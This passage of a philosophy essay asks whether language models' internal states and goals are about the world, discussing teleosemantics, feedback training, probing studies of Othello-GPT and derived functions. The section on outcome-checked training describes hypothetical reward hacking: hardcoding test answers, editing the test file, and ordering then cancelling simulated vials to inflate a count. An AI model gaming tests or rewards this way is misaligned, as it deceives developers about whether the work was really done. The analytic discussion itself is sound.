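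This may be why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the argument most plausible for board games. A model that learns from records of legal moves does better if it keeps track of the position, and these records, unlike delivery notes, can hardly differ from the events they record. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining may be enough in some limited domains. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" for a theory of how training selects representations. Small models suit this purpose because researchers can observe the relevant quantities directly.

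Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to have become more confident over time that pretraining alone can connect a model to the world. Before they revised their paper, Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, took them to be sympathetic to the view that it does not do so in the right way. He also found it hard to see how predicting missing words could give a model functions directed at particular things. In the revision they argue that it sometimes can, but in their 2026 post they still call this argument more tentative than their argument from fine-tuning.

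The case that pretraining selects for goals about insulin is much weaker than the case for descriptive states about it. To predict what a nurse who wants insulin will write, the model may need to register that she wants it, but registering a desire is different from having one. The same weights must also predict what the wholesaler who refuses her order will write. A lasting tendency to write whatever would bring insulin to the clinic would make those predictions worse, so training would reduce it. A function also requires past successes, and no prediction made during pretraining brought anyone insulin.

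Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if language models have any implicit intentions, they intend to predict the missing token. But pretraining may not produce even that intention. A heart has the function of pumping blood without having any goal, and a pretrained model may likewise have the function of predicting text without containing a state directed at predicting it well.

### Learning within a prompt

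Coelho Mollo and Millière extend their argument to what a model learns while it reads a prompt. They describe pretraining as an outer loop that adjusts the weights, and prompt processing as an inner loop in which the model adapts to a new task. They cite von Oswald and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict sequences develop something like gradient descent within their processing. If the examples in a prompt set a task about the world, the model may construct an internal objective for that task and favour activation patterns that meet it. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, for instance, a prompt paired colour words with points in a numerical colour space, and the model had to place other words, such as "cyan", whose correct position depends on what the colour looks like.

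The clinic could do something similar by pasting in old messages with the counts from the same days, such as "down to the last box" with a count of ten vials. The model might then estimate the stock from a new message. Its estimate would be right or wrong about the vials, at least to the staff.

The prompt probably does not give any internal state the function of tracking vials. Activations are so short-lived that it is unclear whether any persist because they succeeded. If the model does adjust itself to fit the examples, it can only fit the written counts. If the written count were ten when there were twelve vials, the model would do best by matching the wrong count. Cojocariu considers this case even more clearly confined to language than the others, and his criticism seems fair here.

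An internal objective of this kind would not be a goal of having insulin either. A model that adjusted itself to estimate the stock accurately could be just as accurate when the refrigerator was empty, and nothing in the examples would lead it to order more insulin.

### Fine-tuning for truth

The main argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies on fine-tuning (the training that follows pretraining), and especially on feedback training. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank pairs of answers only by truthfulness. The developers then use direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable without a separate reward model. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this selects internal states for their ability to carry information about the world, because that information helps the model give true answers.

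A model that sometimes makes things up can still have states about the world, because a state can have a function that it often fails to perform. This claim covers only subjects in which the feedback training emphasised accuracy.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye see fine-tuning as further training in token prediction. People may decide which completion counts as correct, but "from start to finish, LLMs are trained to predict tokens". This may describe the model's outputs correctly, but the function of a state depends on why training kept it. A piano student only ever presses keys, but what she learns depends on whether her teacher corrects wrong notes or bad rhythm. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* makes this point about feedback training, arguing that it tends to select against semantically inappropriate outputs because they are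 inappropriate.

Grindrod raises a different objection, that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and does not explain why language models are so impressive. Grindrod thinks it would therefore be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model has states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple organisms have states with content. They could add that fine-tuning has become less marginal, since they describe it in their 2026 post as increasingly central to what models can do.

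These accounts also have a consequence similar to the one in the accidental network case. If pretraining alone happened to give one model exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned model, its states would lack whatever connection with the world fine-tuning had given the fine-tuned model's states.

The ICML paper raises a more serious problem. It agrees that fine-tuning changes what a model's states represent, but argues that the change redirects them toward human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgements of outputs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly observes that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers by truth, but they can only apply their own opinion of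 what is true.

### When the raters are wrong

An invented example shows how much this matters. A model answers questions about medicines, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. In 95% of cases the true answer is also the one the raters believe, and the model gives it. In the other 5% the raters are mistaken. There the model gives the true answer with probability σ(*θ*) = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*) and otherwise gives the answer the raters believe. The number *θ* is a weight that training can adjust. If the reward follows what the raters believe, the expected reward is

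*R*(*θ*) = 0.95 + 0.05(1 − σ(*θ*)).

The slope of *R* is −0.05σ(*θ*)(1 − σ(*θ*)). At *θ* = 0, the model gives the true answer in half of the disputed cases, and the slope is −0.05 × 0.25 = −0.0125. Because the slope is negative, training raises the reward by lowering *θ*. When *θ* reaches −3, the model gives the true answer in fewer than 5% of the disputed cases.

If the reward followed the truth instead, the expected reward would be 0.95 + 0.05σ(*θ*), and the slope at *θ* = 0 would be +0.0125. Training would then make the model more truthful. If the raters were never mistaken, there would be no disputed cases, so the expected reward would be 1 for every value of *θ* and the slope would be zero. Training would then favour neither truth nor the raters' beliefs, because the two would always agree.

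Careful raters can change the direction of selection. Suppose that in a fraction *q* of the disputed cases they look up the answer, discover their mistake and reward the truth. The slope at *θ* = 0 becomes 0.0125(2*q* − 1), which is positive when *q* is above 0.5. With *q* = 0.8, it is +0.0075. So how far feedback training selects for truth depends partly on how the developers organise the raters' work. If the developers use a reward model, its errors matter as well, because the model being trained then learns from predicted verdicts instead of the raters' actual ones.

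The example supports the ICML paper's conclusion in one respect. Once we know what the raters believe, the truth makes no further difference to the reward. But this alone does not show that the model's states are about beliefs. A child might learn the word "dog" from parents who mistake wolves for dogs. They praise her when she calls a wolf a dog and correct her when she doesn't, so the slope has the same sign as in the example. We would still say her word is about dogs and her parents have taught her to misapply it.

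The parallel partly supports Coelho Mollo and Millière. The child will probably meet other dogs and other people, who can correct her, whereas the model's training may end with the raters' mistakes uncorrected. We can infer from the slope that training will teach the model those mistakes, but not whether the result is a false state about medicines or an accurate state about what raters believe. Choosing between these descriptions requires a further principle. The choice would also make little difference to how capable the model is. The ICML paper argues that, at least for understanding, a system can be competent about the world even if its representations are not directed at the world.

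### A connection borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu would object to feedback training even if the raters were always right. A rater reads an answer, compares it with what she believes, and makes a judgement that reaches the model as a number. In his view, the rater has the connection with the world, and the model has one only through her. He lists three ways the model differs from the frog: selection acts on it through text rather than through the world, its standard of success comes from the raters rather than from its own life, and its states help it produce acceptable language rather than survive.

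The example of a police dog trained to find drugs casts doubt on the importance of the last two differences. The handler decides what counts as success, and the dog gains nothing from finding drugs except the reward. Yet it seems reasonable to say that the dog has learned to detect drugs, or at least their smell. So a learner can have states about something even if other people set the standard and the learner has no use for the thing itself. But the dog does smell the drugs, so the example doesn't affect Cojocariu's point about text. To defend that point, he has to explain why information about uranium can reach a student through words but information about insulin can't reach a model that way.

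In a comment on the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a fine-tuned model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that might keep the clinic's refrigerator at a steady temperature. People adjust both and judge whether they succeed. For this purpose, there may be no important difference. A teleosemanticist could accept that the controller's reading is about the temperature without crediting the controller with a mind.

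Goals raise a difficulty that none of these replies addresses. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is mainly about factual accuracy, which is a standard for descriptive states. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness also involve the world, because whether an answer helps depends on what happens when someone uses it. But raters often judge an answer before anyone has used it. If raters just read the clinic model's orders, no wholesaler received them and no insulin arrived. The raters rewarded orders they expected to work, so an order to a wholesaler that had closed would have scored just as well if they believed it was still trading.

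This makes the goal harder to connect with insulin than the low-stock state is. When a rater checks a statement about insulin, an existing fact may have influenced her belief, but the delivery that would satisfy an order has not happened when she checks it and never will. On a strict selected-effects view, the goal state cannot have the function of getting insulin onto the shelf, because earlier versions of it repeatedly earned approval but never put any insulin there. The conclusion would change if the clinic gave its feedback at the end of the month, after checking the refrigerator, because real deliveries would then help explain why training kept the state. It would also change if the goal could take its content from the model's existing states about insulin, without needing its own history of successful deliveries.

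### Passed tests and working programs

Outcome-checked training does not use a rater's opinion when scoring. Suppose developers ask the clinic model to write a program that calculates how many vials to order, given the current stock and expected use. A test suite runs the program on 20 cases and gives a reward of 1 if all the results are correct. A working program will pass, but so will one that lists the 20 cases with their answers and gives nonsense for anything else. Both earn the same reward, so this training does not favor the working program. Which one the model learns to write will depend on what it was already likely to write and which is easier to find.

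If developers choose new test cases at random each time, a list of answers to earlier tests is useless. A program that is wrong in 1% of cases will still pass 20 random tests with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. With 500 tests, the probability falls to about 0.7%. Adding tests therefore brings selection for passing closer to selection for working, but only for faults that the tests can reveal. If the model can edit the test file, it can pass without writing a program, however many tests there are.

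For mathematical proofs, the gap can be very small. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so unless the checker has a fault, selecting for accepted proofs also selects for valid ones. The formal statement being proved may still differ from what the mathematician meant. The insulin example is at the other extreme, because no program can inspect a refrigerator through text alone. Someone has to provide either a record of the insulin or a simulation.

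In the simulated clinic, the monthly count of vials gives the model actual successes, which it often lacks in feedback training. Training keeps the states that led to high counts. That makes outcome-checked training a better source of goals than having people read the orders. But the successes are increases in a number. Suppose the simulation adds vials to the stock as soon as the model orders them and doesn't remove them if the model cancels the order after the count. A model that ordered forty vials on the last day of the month and cancelled them the next morning would earn the full reward, and training would favour this over paying for the vials.

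Pilots also learn in simulators, and they want to land real aeroplanes. But a pilot usually wanted to fly before she entered the simulator, and she knows that it stands in for an aeroplane. If the clinic model first acquired its goal in the simulation, it had no earlier goal for the simulation to serve. The developers intended the simulated vials to stand for real ones, but training scored the model on the count and not on their intentions.

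Training on physical outcomes comes closer to selecting for real insulin. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models that learn from the success of their actions, and argue that training keeps some of their states because those states help bring about certain outcomes in the world. They contrast these models with SayCan, in which a language model breaks spoken or written instructions into steps for a robot. They conclude that connecting SayCan's language model to a body gave its states no new content, because nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. For a model's states to gain such content, physical success must have affected its training, but the model itself does not need a body or senses.

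Developers could therefore give a text-trained model this kind of history without giving it a camera. They could put a scale under the insulin shelf of a real clinic, let the model send real orders, and base its reward on the weight at the end of the month. The model would still read and write only text, but the clinic's insulin would help determine which of its states persisted, with no rater's belief in between. Cojocariu's complaint that selection acts on the model only through text would then no longer hold.

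Even then, the scale would measure only weight. Spoiled insulin and a vial of water weigh the same as good insulin, so the training would favour keeping something of the right weight on the shelf. Developers could also test samples from the vials and withhold the reward if they found spoiled insulin or water. Each additional check removes a way for the model to succeed without insulin and strengthens the case that its goal is about insulin.

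The goal that training selects for also affects what the system's descriptive states represent. On Papineau's account, a state that prompts an order represents the condition under which ordering achieves the system's end. If the end is a high count in the simulation, the low-stock state represents that the simulated stock is low. But pretraining and fine-tuning for truth may already have made the same state about real insulin. Philosophers who count only recent selection would have to say that training in the simulated clinic changed what the state is about, even if its connection with words like "refrigerator" and "vial" stayed the same.

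## Testing whether internal states track the world

If pretraining favours states that track the hidden causes of text, researchers should be able to find such states in trained models and see what they do. They have searched most thoroughly in models of board games, where they know the exact position after every move. They have also looked at how language models handle colours, places and dates.

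### Information, use and retention

Researchers sometimes say that a model "represents" something when they have shown only that one of its internal states carries information about that thing. Showing that the model uses this information requires further evidence, and showing that training kept the state because of that use requires more still.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines carrying information in terms of mutual information:

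*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

*H*(*X*) measures the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) measures the uncertainty that remains after learning *Y*. Suppose that insulin is low on half of all days, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, and that the clinic model's low-stock state matches the refrigerator on 90% of low-stock days and 90% of other days. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the insulin. If the list also shows low stock on half of all days, and the state matches it 95% of the time, the state carries about 0.71 bits about the list. Carrying more information about the list doesn't show that the state is about the list. Visual states probably carry more information about the light reaching the eye than about the objects that reflected it, but we still say that people see objects.

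Yetman therefore also requires that the system be able to use the information, that using it enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and that the state play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone who navigates by the map isn't doing anything related to ink.

Probes, like those in the grid experiments, test whether a state carries information about the world. Interventions on activations test whether the model uses that information. If it does, changing the state should change the output in the way the suspected content predicts. Neither method can show whether training kept the state because of its use, since a network that had the same weights by accident would give the same results. Researchers need copies of the model saved during training to learn that.

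### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the position, but working it out takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that starts empty. One version learned from championship games in a collection of about 140,000, and another from 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. The top prediction of the random-game version was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version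 and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe of the random-game version was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe at the same layer of a network with random weights. For the championship version, the lowest error rate was 9.4%. The comparison with a random network matters because these probes were nonlinear, so they could combine activations in complicated ways and compute some of the answer themselves. Simpler linear probes never had an error rate below 20%.

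To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one chosen square. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. In 1,000 positions that could arise in play, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The results from the impossible positions are especially good evidence that the model used the information, because it can't have memorised which moves follow them.

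Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had failed. The model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the label for a black disc changes every turn. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy reached 99.6%. They could then change a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations, which gave 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Making an occupied square look empty gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar intervention results for a model with only four layers, so the method doesn't require a large model.

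The model probably has another way to predict legal moves besides using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, it sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Few squares are empty late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to pick out the legal moves. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the model probably used the board too.

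The evidence that training kept the board state because it was useful is less direct. Li and colleagues compared untrained networks with fully trained ones, which shows that training produced the accurate encoding but not why it persisted. Still, training rewarded only the prediction of moves, and the interventions show that a wrong board state leads to wrong predictions. It is reasonable to infer that the board state lasted because it helped the network predict moves, though researchers would need copies of the network from different points in training to confirm this.

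It is much less clear that the state is about anything beyond the text. No one placed a disc on a board in the 20 million random games, and in any game of Othello the moves fix the position. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a complicated fact about the list of moves. So the board games that best suit Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument can't show what a model tracks when its records are wrong, as the clinic's records can be.

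### Later tests of the board models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports on seven kinds of language model trained on the same games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Different models arranged their internal states so similarly that a program could match them up without any paired examples, in some cases with 99% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard present this as a counterexample to claims that text-only systems cannot solve the symbol grounding problem. But all the models learned from the same transcripts, so we should expect them to resemble one another whether their states are about boards or about lists of moves.

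Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object that probing cannot show which of several decodable states a model uses. They propose testing how the model learns a new task instead. For Othello, they randomly assign a 0 or a 1 to each board position, train the model further on a few examples, and check its predictions for other move sequences. A model that relies on the board state when learning should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers to sequences that lead to different boards. They found that models tended instead to generalise according to which moves were legal next, so different boards with the same legal moves were likely to get the same answer.

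A model of planetary orbits had a similar problem. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, but after further training to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The law also changed with the set of solar systems tested.

These results are compatible with the interventions, because Othello-GPT can use the board to work out legal moves and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns something else. But they show that its use of the board may be narrow. By Yetman's standard, it has robust behaviour related to the board in the task it was trained on, but perhaps not much beyond that task.

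The training data also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Vafa and colleagues about a model trained on championship games. The model could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games did not have this problem. Expert players reach a limited range of positions in familiar ways, so a model can predict their moves fairly well by remembering sequences, whereas random play makes that much harder.

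Cao and colleagues studied how well the random-game model follows the rules. The total probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. (Li and colleagues' much lower figure counted only the model's top prediction.) Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish several ways of breaking the rules. The researchers also built a detector that needed no labelled examples, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% after they broke the activations down into simpler features. These results are evidence that the activations carry information about the rules, but the researchers leave to later work whether the model uses it.

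To test whether a model's internal state tracks the board or only the transcript, researchers would need games in which the same moves can lead to different positions. *MetaOthello* (2026) provides a family of such games, each defined by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how each move changes the board. When the last rule differs, the same moves can leave different discs in place. If a model's internal board followed the right rules for each game, the model would be doing more than recording moves. But it would have to infer which game it was in from the text alone.

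### Colours, places and dates

Iwan Williams, who also proposed the account of deployment functions, reviews similar findings for ordinary language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. The findings concern structural correspondence, in which relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things outside it. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three text-trained models with a standard three-dimensional scheme of how colours look. The match was modest but statistically significant, and words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations.

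Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia, two families of language models. An event's position along certain directions in the activations roughly tracked when it happened. Chen and colleagues then shifted the activations for a city name towards or away from the pattern their probe associated with the city's true coordinates, and asked the model which country the city was in. Shifting them away made the answers significantly worse, while shifting them towards the pattern helped only slightly.

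Williams points out that the match with the world might be a side effect. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in overlapping contexts partly because the colours are similar, so the statistics of colour words resemble the arrangement of colours. A model that used only the statistics would therefore also have states that matched the colours. Chen and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because they did not compare the effect of disrupting geography with the effect of disrupting patterns in how people write about cities.

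Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks such similarities are enough for at least a weak form of reference. He points out that researchers can build a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples by matching how words are arranged in the two languages. He argues that this would be impossible if models learned only how words relate to other words. But two languages could have similar patterns of use, in which case matching those patterns would be enough. The patterns are presumably similar because speakers of both languages live in much the same world and care about much the same things. This supports the claim that models carry information about the world, but it doesn't establish that they use it as information about the world. Søgaard distinguishes the weak form of reference, which is to some other representation of the world, from reference to the world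 itself.

### Newman's objection

Any theory that explains content by structural correspondence has to address an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Bertrand Russell held that we know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic nature. Newman replied that saying only that some relation with a certain structure holds among a set of things tells us hardly more than how many things there are.

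Suppose three activation patterns lie in order along a line, and a clinic contains a stapler, a kettle and a vial of insulin. We can pair the patterns with the objects in that order, then invent a relation that holds between the objects whenever their paired patterns are in order. The patterns now correspond perfectly to the objects, but they clearly aren't about a stapler, a kettle or insulin. Williams gives an exaggerated example of this problem, in which distances between patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy.

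The experiments on places and dates avoid the extreme version of this objection because the researchers chose the pairing and the relation in advance. They paired the activation for "Tokyo" with Tokyo and looked for geographical position, not for any relation that would fit. A match found this way is unlikely to be a coincidence. If a model arranged ten events at random, the chance of getting them all in chronological order would be 1 in 3,628,800 (10!).

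But the researchers could choose this pairing only because people already use "Tokyo" to refer to Tokyo. The match shows that, given what the words refer to, the model arranges cities roughly as they are on Earth. It doesn't explain why the activation should be about Tokyo. A causal-historical theory could explain that by tracing the word's use back to the city. Søgaard favours a similar combination, in which chains of communication are the more natural way to fix what names refer to, and structure is more natural for colour words.

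Othello provides a simple case in which structure alone doesn't determine what an internal state represents. The starting position is symmetrical about the board's diagonals. If we swap every square with its mirror image across one of them, so that the opening move C5 becomes E3, every legal game becomes another legal game. Othello-GPT's internal board therefore fits the mirror-image board as well as the original. Only the way people use the label "C5" determines that it refers to one square rather than the other.

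### Exploiting a correspondence

Williams concludes that a correspondence can give a state content about the world only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, those differences might match some pattern outside, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relations match the external ones. The frog's success doesn't depend on how well its internal relations match those among the asteroids.

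Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of causal sensitivity. They took a vector that a model added when it answered a question about Poland's capital, and added it while the model was processing other countries. "China" then tended to give "Beijing" and "Somalia" to give "Mogadishu", although the change had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that some models use a fixed relation between countries and capitals.

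Success is harder to assess in a text-trained model than in a rat, which gets to the food if it uses its internal map well. A language model takes in and produces text, so it seems to have no task at which matching the world could count as success. Williams answers that the task depends on what training selected for, which is probable text in pretraining and can be truth in feedback training. Even a model with only pretraining might use facts to produce probable text. To continue a story about a character who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce plausible mistakes.

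One proposed experiment would test whether a model relies more on its internal states matching the real world or on their matching the statistics of text. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to match the world more closely, then adjust them to match the text statistics more closely, and see which change improved performance more. This requires a case where the world and the text statistics differ, as they might for Australia if people write about Sydney much more than Canberra.

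The result of this test can depend on how researchers define success. Suppose that for 90 of 100 countries, the city people usually name as the capital is the capital, and that for the other ten they usually name a larger city. Suppose also that the model's later layers output whichever city the earlier layers indicate. If researchers adjust the earlier layers to match the real capitals, the model gives 100 true answers, but only 90 of them are the usual ones. If they adjust the layers to match what people write, it gives 100 usual answers, of which 90 are true. The result then supports the view that the earlier layers track the world if success means giving true answers, but that they track the text if success means giving probable ones, even though the model is the same in both cases.

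Williams accepts that the result can depend on the standard of success, and thinks it should, since the standard comes from the model's own training. But then the training history alone determines the result in a case like this. The experiment is more informative when later layers use what they receive in a further step. If the model in the story about the geographically challenged character starts from the true capitals, replacing them with common mistakes should disrupt the later step and make the text less probable. That would be good evidence that the model was using geography even though its training rewarded only prediction.

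For a model trained with feedback, researchers must also include the raters' beliefs as a third structure in the comparison. At the clinic, they would have to compare the insulin in the refrigerator, the figures on the list and what the staff think is in stock. They would learn most from days when all three differed.

Yetman would also question the emphasis on success. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with north and south reversed will reliably go the wrong way, but she is still using a map of Toronto. If he is right, a model that consistently gave wrong answers could still have states about the world, provided that its errors were systematic and resulted from the information those states carry. Williams could allow for this by saying that the map has its content because of earlier successes.

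### A model of appropriate texts

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* draws on the philosophy of science to treat a language model as something people use to draw conclusions, like a city map or a physicist's model of a pendulum. Ruyant holds that norms of appropriate use, rather than similarity, determine what a model represents, and that these norms may come from its makers, from institutions or from established practice. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, and someone who uses it to find her way around Brussels is misusing it.

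On his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. Developers define this class by filtering the training data and deciding which answers to reward. A conversation with a chatbot is therefore a kind of fiction, in which the user imagines how an appropriate conversation would go. The text can become real if someone adopts it, as an engineer's imagined bridge becomes real when a company builds it. The clinic model's order would be an imagined order until the clinic sent it.

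Ruyant gives three reasons to think that the model represents text rather than the world. Tokens are often fragments of words and stand for nothing in the world, training uses texts instead of data about the world, and the makers call the result a language model. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example already counters the first reason. The second depends on a doubtful contrast between texts and data about the world. Ruyant says that a program trained on molecular data represents molecules, but that program also learns from records produced by instruments and people. It is hard to see why measurements of molecules should qualify as data about the world when a written count of vials does not.

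Ruyant's third reason is more persuasive given his theory, but it also means his conclusion could easily change. If developers sold the clinic model as a way to track medicines, and clinics came to rely on it for that, the norms would arguably make it a representation of the clinic's stock. Ruyant is also asking only what the whole model represents to its users. A state inside it could still track insulin and guide its orders, just as a part inside a clock can control the hands without representing anything to the person reading the time.

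### Knowing where the insulin is

Even if these experiments succeeded completely, they would not settle what a model's goals are about. Li and colleagues did not train Othello-GPT to win. The random-game version tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, but it gives a bad move the same probability as a good one if both are legal. We can't learn anything about wanting to win from its representation of the board, because there is no sign that it has that aim.

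Li and colleagues measured how much each square affected a model's predictions. The model trained on random games relied mainly on the squares that made the predicted move legal, while the model trained on championship games also used many others. This difference reflects the strategic play in the championship games and does not necessarily mean that the model has a goal of winning.

Yetman limits his conditions to descriptive representations. Suppose one clinic asks its model to keep insulin in stock, and another, which is about to close, asks an identical model to use up what it has. Both models could rely on the same descriptive state, a count of the vials. If researchers edited that state to indicate an empty refrigerator, the first model would place an urgent order and the second would treat its task as complete. Because the difference lies in the clinics' instructions, even accurate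 probes for the stock count would not reveal it.

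## How an instruction can give a model a goal it never met in training

The two clinics give identical models opposite instructions, one to keep insulin in stock and the other to use it up. Within seconds the models have opposite goals, without any further training. If a state gets its content only from its own selected-effects function, neither goal is about anything, because training never acted on either state.

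People's desires raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a desire that probably nobody has ever had, to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. On Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it. Selection has never favoured this desire, so it would have no content the first time someone had it. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* counts novel beliefs and desires among the challenges that teleological theories face and other theories of content do not.

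One solution is to build the content from parts, as with next month's delivery. The magnolia desire can get its content from concepts of trees, stars and cabbages, which do have histories. The Encyclopedia notes that Papineau could accept this for novel desires, but would then have to justify treating some desires as built from parts and others as wholes. For the clinic model, this solution requires internal states that are already about insulin and clinics, and philosophers dispute whether training produces any. It also doesn't explain what makes the combination a goal rather than just a thought about insulin in a clinic.

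### Functions that depend on circumstances

Millikan's solution is to let a new item get its function from whatever made it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough definition that covers both selected-effects functions and what Millikan calls derived functions. An item, even the first of its kind, has a derived function if the device that made it has that function in the circumstances and normally performs it by making such an item.

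Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains the idea with Millikan's example of the chameleon. The example assumes that the chameleon's colour serves as camouflage, which biologists may dispute. Selection favoured the pigment mechanism for making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, not for making it a particular colour such as green or brown. This is a relational function, because it concerns how the product relates to something else. On a green leaf, the mechanism has the function of producing green. On a sofa with a pattern no chameleon has ever met, it would have the function of matching that pattern, even if it couldn't do so. The resulting colour has the derived function of hiding the animal.

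Millikan's other main example is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location. The mechanism that produces dances has the function of producing one that fits this location and so sending other bees there. If the nectar is to the southeast, the dance has the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has danced it before.

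Roloff states three conditions for a product to have a derived function:

1. The mechanism that made it has two functions, making the product and bringing about some further effect.
2. It brings about the further effect by first making the product.
3. It made the product in roughly the way it did when it succeeded in the past.

The second condition stops a product from acquiring every function its producer has. A waterfowl's feathers, for example, keep it warm and keep it afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other. The third condition is loose so that a product can be faulty. If it required beliefs to be perfectly made, no belief could be false. A false belief comes from a mechanism that worked only approximately as it does when it produces true ones, but the belief still has a function and a content.

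Garson finds derived functions inelegant and doubts that they can explain much. He argues that a bee can vary the direction and timing of its dance, but no such variation will ever let it represent communism. Roloff agrees about the bee but attributes the limit to the bee's narrow relational function. Humans may have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism would produce a concept with the derived function of collecting information about democracy. Roloff also rejects the charge of inelegance, arguing that derived functions add nothing extra to the theory. Saying that the chameleon's mechanism is now supposed to produce green only describes its relational function together with the leaf.

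### From the instruction to the goal state

An instruction-following mechanism could have an even more flexible relational function, since people can ask for almost anything. During feedback training and outcome-checked training, a model receives many instructions, such as to translate a letter or repair a program. Suppose that training strengthened a mechanism that reads an instruction and builds an activation pattern that steers the rest of the model's work. The mechanism succeeded in all these cases because the result fitted the instruction. Its success therefore depended on a relation, so its functions would parallel the bee's.

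| | Honeybee | Clinic model |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favoured | The mechanism that produces dances | The mechanism that carries out instructions |
| Relational function | To make a dance that fits the nectar's location, and so send bees there | To build a state that fits the instruction, and so bring about what it calls for |
| Circumstance | Nectar to the southeast | "Keep the clinic stocked with insulin" |
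| New product | This dance | This activation pattern |
| Derived function | To send bees southeast | To keep the clinic stocked with insulin |

On this account, the goal state already has content the first time it occurs. The same mechanism gives the second clinic's model the opposite goal.

The account requires the mechanism to have a function. Roloff stresses that a producer without functions can't pass any on to its products. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting refusals as well as compliance, so a model with only pretraining might write the same order in response to the same prompt without having a goal about insulin.

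Later training might still produce separate habits, one for letters and another for programs, instead of a general mechanism. Developers can test for this. For example, 200 actions and 5,000 objects combine into a million possible instructions. If a model trains on 10,000 of them, or 1%, and follows the rest almost as well, it must have learned something more general than a list of habits.

On the teleosemantic account, the derived function also depends on what the instruction's words refer to, which causal-historical theories aim to explain. If those theories are right, "insulin" in the manager's sentence refers to the hormone because of how people have used the word. The mechanism's function is to bring about what the instruction calls for, so the goal state's derived function concerns the hormone too, even if training never selected for anything specific to insulin. On Twin Earth, where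 people use "insulin" for another molecule, the same mechanism would produce a goal about that molecule, provided that its function is to follow words as their users mean them.

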